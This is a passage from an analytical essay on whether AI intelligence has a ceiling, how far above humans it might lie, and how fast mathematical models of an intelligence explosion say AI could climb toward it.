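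If a computer that used all of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, a civilisation could reach the highest intelligence its own star can support and still have further to go. Ord expects this to take a long time. The volume occupied by a civilisation that spreads at a steady speed grows with the cube of time, so after ten times as long it is a thousand times as large. Because no civilisation can spread faster than light, it cannot sustain exponential expansion, which would eventually outpace cubic growth by any margin.

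Ord also notes that people discussing AI that improves itself sometimes implicitly assume that only the first ceiling would stop it. They then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If one of the lower ceilings stops it instead, the system could be far more able than any person and still make mistakes that a better design would avoid. Two AI systems that improve themselves separately could also stop at different levels of ability.

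### What "near the ceiling" means

A system that answers 90 percent of questions correctly makes one mistake in every ten. At 99 percent it makes one in a hundred, and at 99.9 percent one in a thousand. At 100 percent it never makes a mistake, so the average time between mistakes is infinite. Ord uses this example to show that a quantity can go to infinity on one scale while only reaching 100 percent on another. The infinity doesn't require anything impossible, only perfect reliability at a certain kind of task, and there may be many other things the system can't do at all.

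He makes the same point about a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It estimates the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection at any length. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

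A quantity that goes to infinity still does so on a logarithmic scale. The infinity disappears only when the new scale fits the whole range into a finite space, as percentages do. Hutter does the reverse. He gives a perfect chess program an intelligence I of 1, then measures every program by 1/(1 − I), which turns 0.99 into 100 and 1 into infinity. The time between mistakes is calculated the same way. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly better than one at 0.5. But he also suggests that among nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as a fraction of a second decides a race.

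A system at 99 percent is one point from the top or infinitely far from it, depending on the scale. The choice of scale matters for the claim that the rise of AI can happen only once. Going from 50 to 99 percent nearly doubles the number of successes, and no later improvement can double it again. But the same change cuts the number of failures by a factor of fifty, and another fiftyfold cut, to 99.98 percent, is still possible in principle. If physical limits prevent any machine from exceeding 99.98 percent, that is the ceiling on both scales. Until someone shows where that limit is, calling a system "near the ceiling" means little without a scale and a reason for choosing it.

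How much a small gain in accuracy matters can depend on the consequences of a mistake. An increase from 99 to 99.98 percent makes little difference in a spelling checker, but in a system that lands aircraft, it reduces failed landings from one in 100 to one in 5,000. A landing system that is 99 percent accurate therefore still has much room for improvement, even though its score is close to the maximum.

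### One ability or many

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that it doesn't, because intelligence has many dimensions and a mind can be ahead on some and behind on others. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can't do anything else. If he is right, a single ceiling on intelligence might make no more sense than a single ceiling on athletic ability, since the best possible sprinter and the best possible weightlifter would have very different bodies.

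Psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether human intelligence is one ability or several. Legg and Hutter report that Louis Thurstone counted seven primary abilities and J. P. Guilford counted 120, while Charles Spearman emphasized that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and called the common factor g, for general intelligence. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialized abilities below it. But g describes a pattern among human beings, who all have similar brains. Hutter's example of a machine without that pattern is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which might have been the best player on Earth but couldn't do anything else.

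Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, agree that intelligence isn't a single number and that abilities can run into bottlenecks, but they don't think this offers much comfort. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

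This reply is enough to defend the possibility of superintelligence. If one system does better than another at every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so comparing them doesn't require a single scale. If it does better at nearly every task, only odd weights would put it behind. But the reply doesn't show that there is a single ceiling. Among the best possible systems of a given size, one might be better at mathematics and another at reading faces, with no way to improve either ability without reducing the other. The limit would then be a boundary with many points instead of one highest point, and AI could reach different parts of it at different times.

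François Chollet, an AI researcher, disagrees with the usual approach in another way. As Ord summarises his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns a wide variety of skills, so it is measured as ability per unit of input, which might be training data, built-in knowledge or computation. A system that had memorised the answers to every exam would score badly on intelligence despite its high ability.

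A ceiling on intelligence could limit how much a system learns from a given amount of data or from a given amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues report that AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more. Its performance is therefore a ceiling on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. But AIXI would need infinite computation, so it is about the least efficient learner possible per unit of computation. A real machine has limited data and computation, and nobody yet knows how well the best possible one would do.

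## How far above human beings does the ceiling lie?

The argument's second premise is that the ceiling lies far above human beings. One way to measure the distance is to estimate how much more computation machines could have and how much better software could use it. In March 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that improvements in software, chips and energy could together increase effective compute by 32 orders of magnitude. Some parts of that estimate are much better supported than others.

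### Davidson's estimate

Davidson starts with software. He estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform in about thirty years. He assumes that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ operations, because that would put it as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, people would learn with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Software could therefore become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient just by learning as efficiently as people do.

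People probably aren't the most efficient learners possible either. They spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and they learn little from much of what they see and hear. Their brains also have to meet biological constraints, and evolution produced those brains by blind search. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, bringing the total for software to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

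Chips could add about 6 orders before they reach the Landauer limit, or only 2 if chipmakers stay with the present technology.

Davidson's energy estimate starts from AI chips' share of the world's electricity use, which he puts at 0.1 to 0.3 percent. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Together these make a factor of 300,000, which he rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's light would provide a billion times more, or another 9 orders of magnitude.

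| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Learning as efficiently as a person | 5 | GPT-6, at an assumed 10²⁹ operations |
| Better data and algorithms than a person has | 4 to 10 | Human lifetime learning |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | 6 | Chips of March 2025 |
| Solar energy on Earth, and a larger share for AI | 5 | AI's electricity use in early 2025 |
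| The sun's whole output | 9 | Solar energy on Earth |

With 7 for the second row, the total is 32. The total falls to 23 without the sun's whole output, and software alone gives 12. Davidson warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits. He also thinks the limits on software and chips might be higher than his figures.

### The weakest numbers

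The figure for GPT-6 was a forecast, and it now looks high. OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the company has generally kept its training computation secret since GPT-4, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly. They can estimate how much energy 10²⁹ operations would take. At the efficiency of 2025's chips, the total would be 10¹⁶ joules, or more than a gigawatt for a hundred days, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The true requirement would be higher, because chips in real training runs fall well short of their theoretical speed. If OpenAI used a hundredth as much computation, the number in the first row of the table would fall from 5 to 3.

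But the first row measures how far AI software lags behind people, and only the second row, 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, measures how far the software ceiling lies above them. This second figure is the least certain in the estimate. Davidson got it largely by interviewing people about how software might improve on the brain and how big they guessed the gains would be, and he describes the results as especially speculative. Hardware has made gains of this size, with transistors becoming about a hundred million times cheaper between 1969 and 2005, but training methods have never improved nearly as much.

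The figure of 10²⁴ operations for human learning is also uncertain, because estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The figure counts only what happens after birth, but hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already shaped the brain a baby is born with. If we counted that evolution as part of the learning, people would look far less efficient.

The physics behind the energy figures is firmer, but reaching them would take bold engineering. Three thousand times the energy that people use now is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including the part that falls on oceans and clouds. A much more modest estimate would include 3 orders of magnitude for catching up with human learning, 4 for improving on it, 2 for better silicon chips, and 2 for giving AI a tenth or more of today's electricity. The total is still 11 orders of magnitude,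 or a factor of a hundred billion.

The hardware limits can also be compared with human brains instead of today's AI. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 10 watts, it gets 10¹⁴ operations from each joule, about ten times as many as a 2025 chip. Davidson's limit for chips is 300,000 times the brain's figure. All eight billion human brains together use about 80 gigawatts, and the Earth-based solar power in Davidson's estimate would give AI more than 100,000 times as much. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that machines on Earth could do tens of billions of times as much raw computation as all living people, before any improvement in software.

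### What the extra computation would buy

A billion times more computation doesn't make a system a billion times more intelligent. If a company had a thousand times more employees, it would get more done, but its best idea might not be much better.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a millionfold increase in effective compute could be used to run a thousand times more copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports his estimate and gives an example in which 30,000 AI researchers, as capable as top human experts and thinking at 30 times human speed, become 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also be better than the top human expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

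On these numbers, copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, or 3.6 of the 6 orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of 250 comes from better thinking. The calculation is rough, and the people who made it put little faith in the exact figures. But it sensibly separates three ways a machine could outdo people: thinking faster, existing in more copies, and having better thoughts. There may be much more room for improvement in some of these than in others.

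### Limits on neurons

Some biologists suspect that brains are already close to the best that neurons can do. Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) explains that as a brain grows, its cells lie further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. An elephant's brain is five million times larger than a honeybee's, and signals take more than a hundred times longer to cross it. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry the signals, would help, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. As axons thicken, wiring also takes up a growing share of the brain.

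Primates partly escaped this problem because most of their neurons stay small as their brains get bigger. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Making neurons smaller still would bring them closer together, but they would become unreliable. A neuron fires when tiny valves called ion channels open and let charged atoms through. Heat can open a single channel at random, so a neuron needs many channels for these accidents to average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide are too noisy to work, because a single channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred.

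Even so, Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on what brains can do. These limits also apply to only one kind of component. Engineers who run into trouble with a transistor can design a different one, whereas evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. A machine also doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 percent of an animal's food. Fox's evidence suggests that people won't evolve into much better thinkers, but it has little bearing on computers.

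### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on the same 10 watts. If he's right, Davidson's chips can't be 300,000 times as energy-efficient as a brain. By the time AI matched people, most of the possible improvement in hardware would already have been made, leaving little room for a sudden leap beyond them.

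Cannell's case rests on a stricter version of the Landauer limit. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell says that this minimum applies only to a switch that is wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times as much. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long and using roughly 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. For all the brain's wiring, this gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

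He then treats each synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a device that multiplies two numbers. It represents the numbers as amounts of charge instead of digits, and needs about 100,000 charged particles to be as precise as an 8-bit number. That adds 0.1 to 1 watt. Since the brain runs on about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size.

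*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A reliable bit does need a larger store of energy, but a computer can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require a machine to multiply with quantities of charge. The minimum energy for an 8-bit multiplication in a digital circuit is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 on Cannell's account. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

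Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, not reversible ones, and conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. This concession matters because a limit on the machines that engineers know how to build today isn't the kind of ceiling the argument depends on.

His account of wires had problems even within those bounds. A prize contest invited experts to challenge his claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* records the outcome. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the wire isn't copying a bit from tile to tile. Another entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10 femtojoules, 200 times more.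 The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

Cannell may still be right about what is practical. Engineering problems make wires on real chips lose about as much energy as he predicts, and nobody knows how soon anyone will solve them. But even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would limit only what a machine could do with 10 watts, and a data centre can use tens of millions of times as much power. Cannell himself expects that future computers could run up to a trillion brain-sized minds on the world's power supply.

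### Speed and copies

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare neurons that fire about a hundred times a second with transistors that switch billions of times. Even if doing the work of one nerve impulse took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year's thought in under an hour. They consider this assumption generous to the brain, and conclude that existing transistors are fast enough, though they don't claim that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

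By Cannell's own figures, a machine could run far faster than a human brain, although he objects that speed takes energy and that brains are slow because running slowly uses less of it. He calculates that an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than a human one would give off about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens. Its heat would be about as concentrated as that of a modern graphics chip, which engineers already know how to cool. A brain-sized machine would become hotter than the surface of the sun only at a million times human speed, when it would give off 10 megawatts. A larger machine could spread out the heat, but signals would take longer to cross it.

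Copying an AI is even easier. Training a person to be a surgeon takes decades, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once an AI has a skill, making another AI with the same skill takes only a file transfer and enough chips to run it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that copies could trade experiences and would never need to sleep. The number of copies depends only on the supply of chips and energy, which Davidson found could grow by many orders of magnitude.

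Speed and copies would be enough to make an AI superintelligent on some definitions. A million copies of a very good engineer, each working a thousand times faster than a person, would outdo any engineering firm at most projects that don't depend on slow experiments. So the ceiling on what AI could *do* is very probably far above human beings, even if no machine ever has a thought beyond the best human thinkers.

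Greater speed isn't much of a reply to people who doubt that machines could think *better*. Walsh, borrowing an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

### Quality of thought

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people, unlike dogs, face no such barrier. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, by analogy with universal computers. Any ordinary computer can run every program that any other can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that human beings crossed a similar threshold in their ability to create explanations, so a person can understand anything that can be understood, perhaps with a computer to supply speed and memory. On his view, a superintelligence could be faster than people and remember more, but it would have no kind of understanding that they lack.

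Deutsch's claim is hard to test, since nobody can point to an explanation that people are unable to grasp. If it is true, people have in one sense already reached the top. But being universal doesn't determine the time and resources a mind needs. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand, and the result was badly wrong. He was a universal computer, able to do every operation that a modern weather computer does, but he was too slow to be a useful forecaster. Two minds could both be universal explainers even if one needed a million years to find what the other found in a day. The argument from a ceiling requires only a large difference in what minds can achieve with the same time and resources, and Deutsch's claim doesn't exclude that.

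Kaj Sotala looks for such differences in psychological research on experts. His *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. Most of the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away.

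The tournament scored forecasters from 0, for perfect foresight, to 2, with 0.5 for guessing. After the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Forecasters would get those scores by always giving a 65 percent or a 57 percent chance, respectively, to what actually happened. In the second year the superforecasters improved to 0.07, which corresponds to 81 percent.

Sotala sees room for AI to do better still. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually keep track of about three causes and six steps, probably because their working memory is limited. Computer models can handle thousands of variables. An AI could also investigate several parts of a question at once and combine the results, whereas members of a human team have to read much of the same material and explain their findings to one another. Even a few more variables might help a lot. One professor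 predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well from only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, while less skilled experts considered two of these and relied mostly on ideology.

I think this is good evidence that most people are far from the limit, and weaker evidence about the best people. A score of 0.07 is already close to 0, so further improvement must come mainly on harder questions. The superforecasters' results there aren't encouraging, because the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years ahead. A better mind might be able to predict further ahead, or those events may depend on so many accidents that no mind could predict them.

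Sotala's other evidence comes from evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet only people build particle accelerators. A modest change in a brain can therefore greatly expand what an animal can do, and it would be a strange coincidence if the last useful change had happened just before recorded history began. Deutsch could reply that this change was the step to universality, which can happen only once.

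Walsh writes that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit, but "equally, there's little reason" to suppose that the limit is far beyond it. I agree that nobody has proved either, but the two possibilities don't seem equally likely to me. The best human thinkers could be near the limit only if evolution had found nearly the best possible design while using slow, noisy parts and keeping the brain small enough for birth.

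### Chess and Go

Board games are the clearest test of quality, because machines have already passed the best people and kept improving. In 1967 the program Mac Hack entered human chess tournaments and played at the level of a modest club player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so machines took thirty years to cross most of the human range.

In 1997, Deep Blue relied heavily on speed, examining about 200 million chess positions a second. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with results worthy of a world champion while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better software had achieved similar strength with a ten-thousandth of the search.

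The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best programs are rated around 3,600. Their ratings come from games between programs and may not match the human scale exactly, but taken at face value, they mean that Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against one of them. A club player rated 1,500 is about 1,400 points below Carlsen's peak, so the gap between the best programs and Carlsen is about half the gap between Carlsen and the club player.

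Chess programs may not be able to go much higher on the rating scale. When DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Draws between top programs are now so common that organisers often make them start from lopsided positions. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, in which case a perfect player couldn't beat an opponent that made no serious mistakes. If a perfect player scored 55 percent against today's best program, its rating would be only about 35 points higher.

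Go is different, because the usual rules give one side an extra half point, so games can't be drawn. In 2008 a program could beat a professional only with a head start of nine stones, traditionally the largest handicap. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A later version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, then beat that version by 89 games to 11. People cannot have been close to perfect play, because the program that beat them so consistently lost heavily to another program a few months later.

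Machines need much more practice than people to get this good. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a Go professional plays about 40,000 games during training, and AlphaZero needed about a hundred times as many to reach champion level. *Brain Efficiency* gives the same figure for both, but its inputs for AlphaZero, 100,000 rounds of training on 4,000 positions each, multiply to 400 million positions, or four million games at 100 positions a game. The professional was therefore ahead by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, but AlphaZero made up the difference with speed, finishing its training in about 30 hours.

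Chess and Go suit machines unusually well. The rules never change, a program can easily play millions of practice games, and every game ends with a clear result. Running a country has none of these features. The two games prove that human beings can be far below the ceiling at something they have studied intensely for centuries, but not that the same is true of politics or physics.

Even in Go, a program can surpass the best people and still be far from perfect. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found a way to surround KataGo's stones without KataGo detecting the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it the following year to win 14 of 15 games against a top program, without a computer's help during play.

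## How fast would AI climb in models of an intelligence explosion?

The argument's third premise, that the climb to the ceiling is short by historical standards, needs its own support, because even if the ceiling were a trillion times above human level, AI could take ten years or ten thousand to reach it. Much of that support comes from mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. In these models, the length of the climb depends heavily on whether each improvement shortens or lengthens the wait for the next.

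### The growth equation

Many of the models use a version of this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems, on a scale that starts at 1, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the initial speed, and r determines how the speed changes as ability grows.

If r is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so its percentage growth rate stays constant and its ability rises exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, doubling ability less than doubles the pace of improvement, so the percentage growth rate falls over time, although ability never stops rising. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with ability, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth is then hyperbolic, and ability in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

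*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for how long ability would take to become infinite. When ability starts at 1, the formula is 1/(k(r − 1)), where k is the initial growth rate. Suppose k is 0.69 a year, enough to double ability annually if the rate never changed, and r is 1.2. The formula then gives 1/(0.69 × 0.2), or about 7.2 years. Most of the growth happens at the very end. Ability takes 11 months to double for the first time and 5.4 years to rise a thousandfold, and it has risen a trillionfold with about ten days left.

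With the same initial growth, other values of r give very different climbs:

| r | Thousandfold rise | Millionfold rise | Trillionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 years | 107 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |

All these times shrink in proportion if growth starts faster. If the initial rate were enough to double ability in a month instead of a year, the trillionfold rise would take just over seven months with r at 1.2. Even with r at 0.8, a thousandfold rise would take less than two years, though a trillionfold rise would take 150 years. So a large, sudden jump in AI ability doesn't require r above 1, but a far larger rise in a short time probably does.

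Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes growth would become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model stops applying before that point, and people who model intelligence explosions generally do the same. A hyperbola could describe AI progress well for only a few years and still cover most of the growth.

### Where r comes from

Ord derives r from a theory about human research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology improves according to

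dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is above 0, and it allows for ideas that get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times better, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

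With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the population has grown too.

AI could make the research workforce grow much faster. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the computation devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A gives

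dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r equal to 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. When the software becomes four times as efficient, the larger workforce multiplies percentage growth by 2.6, but new ideas also become harder to find, which halves it. Overall, percentage growth rises by about a third.

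The A in this version measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord notes that *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) uses the same measure, which avoids having to put intelligence on a scale. He describes the result as a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but none of them is necessarily cleverer than a person. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer, but he adds that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

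### Forethought's estimates

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to find out which side of the threshold AI research is on. They imagine that AI systems have taken over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed, so only software improves. They then compare how fast software efficiency and the human research workforce have grown in the past. In Jones's equation, steady growth requires λ times the growth rate of the workforce to equal β times the growth rate of technology. So if software efficiency has doubled more than once for every doubling of the workforce, λ must be larger than β.

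Estimates of software progress vary. The computation needed to train an image recognition system to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for some of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that AI systems able to automate the research could create far more advanced ones within months.

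Forethought uses r for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a central value of 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 gives an exponent of 1.17 if researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), but only 1.08 if λ is 0.5. If ability starts by doubling once a year, a trillionfold rise takes 8.6 years with an exponent of 1.17 and nearly 16 years with 1.08.

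The range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both rapid acceleration and a gradual slowdown. A forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These favour acceleration but fall on both sides of 1, and the post warns that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Acceleration is therefore plausible, but the available evidence is far from establishing it.

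Davidson and Houlden also give a probability of about 60 percent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. If effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, three years of progress multiplies it by a thousand and ten years by ten billion. Their central expectation is therefore that AI would accelerate sharply but cover only part of the distance to the ceiling within a year.

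Those probabilities depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A reader objected that the simulations used too narrow a range of values for this. Davidson called the criticism "totally fair" and agreed that a wider range would give more probability to really dramatic explosions.

### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that AI improves continuously and uses each tiny improvement immediately. Real developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and his main result is that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

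If every round of improvement takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount to AI's ability, so the total after any number of years is finite, however large the gains are. To reach infinite ability by a certain date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which is possible only if the time per round shrinks towards zero.

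For infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time, the rounds also have to shorten fast enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that double the speed of computers and so finish their next round of work in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If the rounds instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, about 12,000 fit into the first ten years. The number keeps growing over time, but it is never infinite.

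If the rounds shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a limited time, ability reaches infinity within that time even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improving the main training of a language model takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffolding (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

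If there is a minimum time between AI generations and each generation multiplies ability by the same factor, growth settles into a fast exponential. If each generation takes a month and doubles ability, a trillionfold rise takes 40 months, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. If each generation adds only 10 percent, the same rise takes 290 months, or about 24 years.

A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee slow growth, however. Suppose each monthly round adds an amount equal to the square of current ability. Starting at 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, then passes ten trillion in the sixth month. The curve never becomes vertical, but it would be hard to distinguish from one that does. The growth equation with r at 2 makes the same assumption about gains, and it reaches infinity only because it ignores the length of the rounds.

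### From human speed to saturation

Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round would bring the same percentage gain. His phases follow from that assumption and a minimum time per generation. An example with invented numbers shows how they fit together.

Suppose that at first people do all the research, and ability doubles every twelve months. Then AI starts to take over, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After 24 doublings, or a little over nine years, ability is 17 million times its starting level and a doubling takes about a month. If doublings can't get any faster, ability then doubles every month and reaches a trillion times its starting level about ten and a half years from the start.

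Without the minimum, ability would become infinite after exactly ten years. It would have risen a trillionfold about two months earlier, so the minimum delays that rise by only eight months. The same rise would take 40 years if people did all the research at their original pace.

Saturation, the slowing of growth near a ceiling, comes last. In the simplest model, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling ability has reached. It is down 0.1 percent at a thousandth of the ceiling, 10 percent at a tenth, and 50 percent at half. If the ceiling were a trillion times the starting level, ability would climb eleven of the twelve orders of magnitude before its growth rate had fallen by more than 10 percent. If ability doubled every month before the slowdown, AI would then go from half the ceiling to 99 percent of it in less than seven months.

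### Chalmers on diminishing returns

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on his proportionality thesis, which implies a constant percentage gain per round of design. If a system is 10 percent better than its designer, it can design one that is 10 percent better than itself. The thesis puts no limit on how long a round takes, so at that rate a trillionfold rise could take 24 years if each round takes a month, or 290 years if each takes a year.

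Chalmers considers two structural obstacles besides diminishing returns: intelligence might have a limit close to the human level, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He answers the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. He cites Alan Turing, who was better at design than an average person by a relatively small amount but designed a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

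Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability don't rise together.

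These criticisms seem right, but they leave open how quickly returns diminish, and the models' results depend heavily on that rate. If the gains halve each round, ability soon stalls. If each gain is 10 percent divided by the round number (10 percent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5), ability never stalls, though it takes more than 600 rounds to double. In Jones's equation, growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if AI adds researchers quickly enough.

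Ord makes a point similar to Thorstad's, but Ord's also applies to sceptics. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns over the whole climb, so no measurement over part of the climb can confirm or rule out infinite growth. For example, monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 might look like the start of a hyperbola. If that pattern continued, ability would never become infinite, but it would rise a trillionfold in less than three years.

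### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't provided evidence to match, though he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Besides Chalmers, his main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

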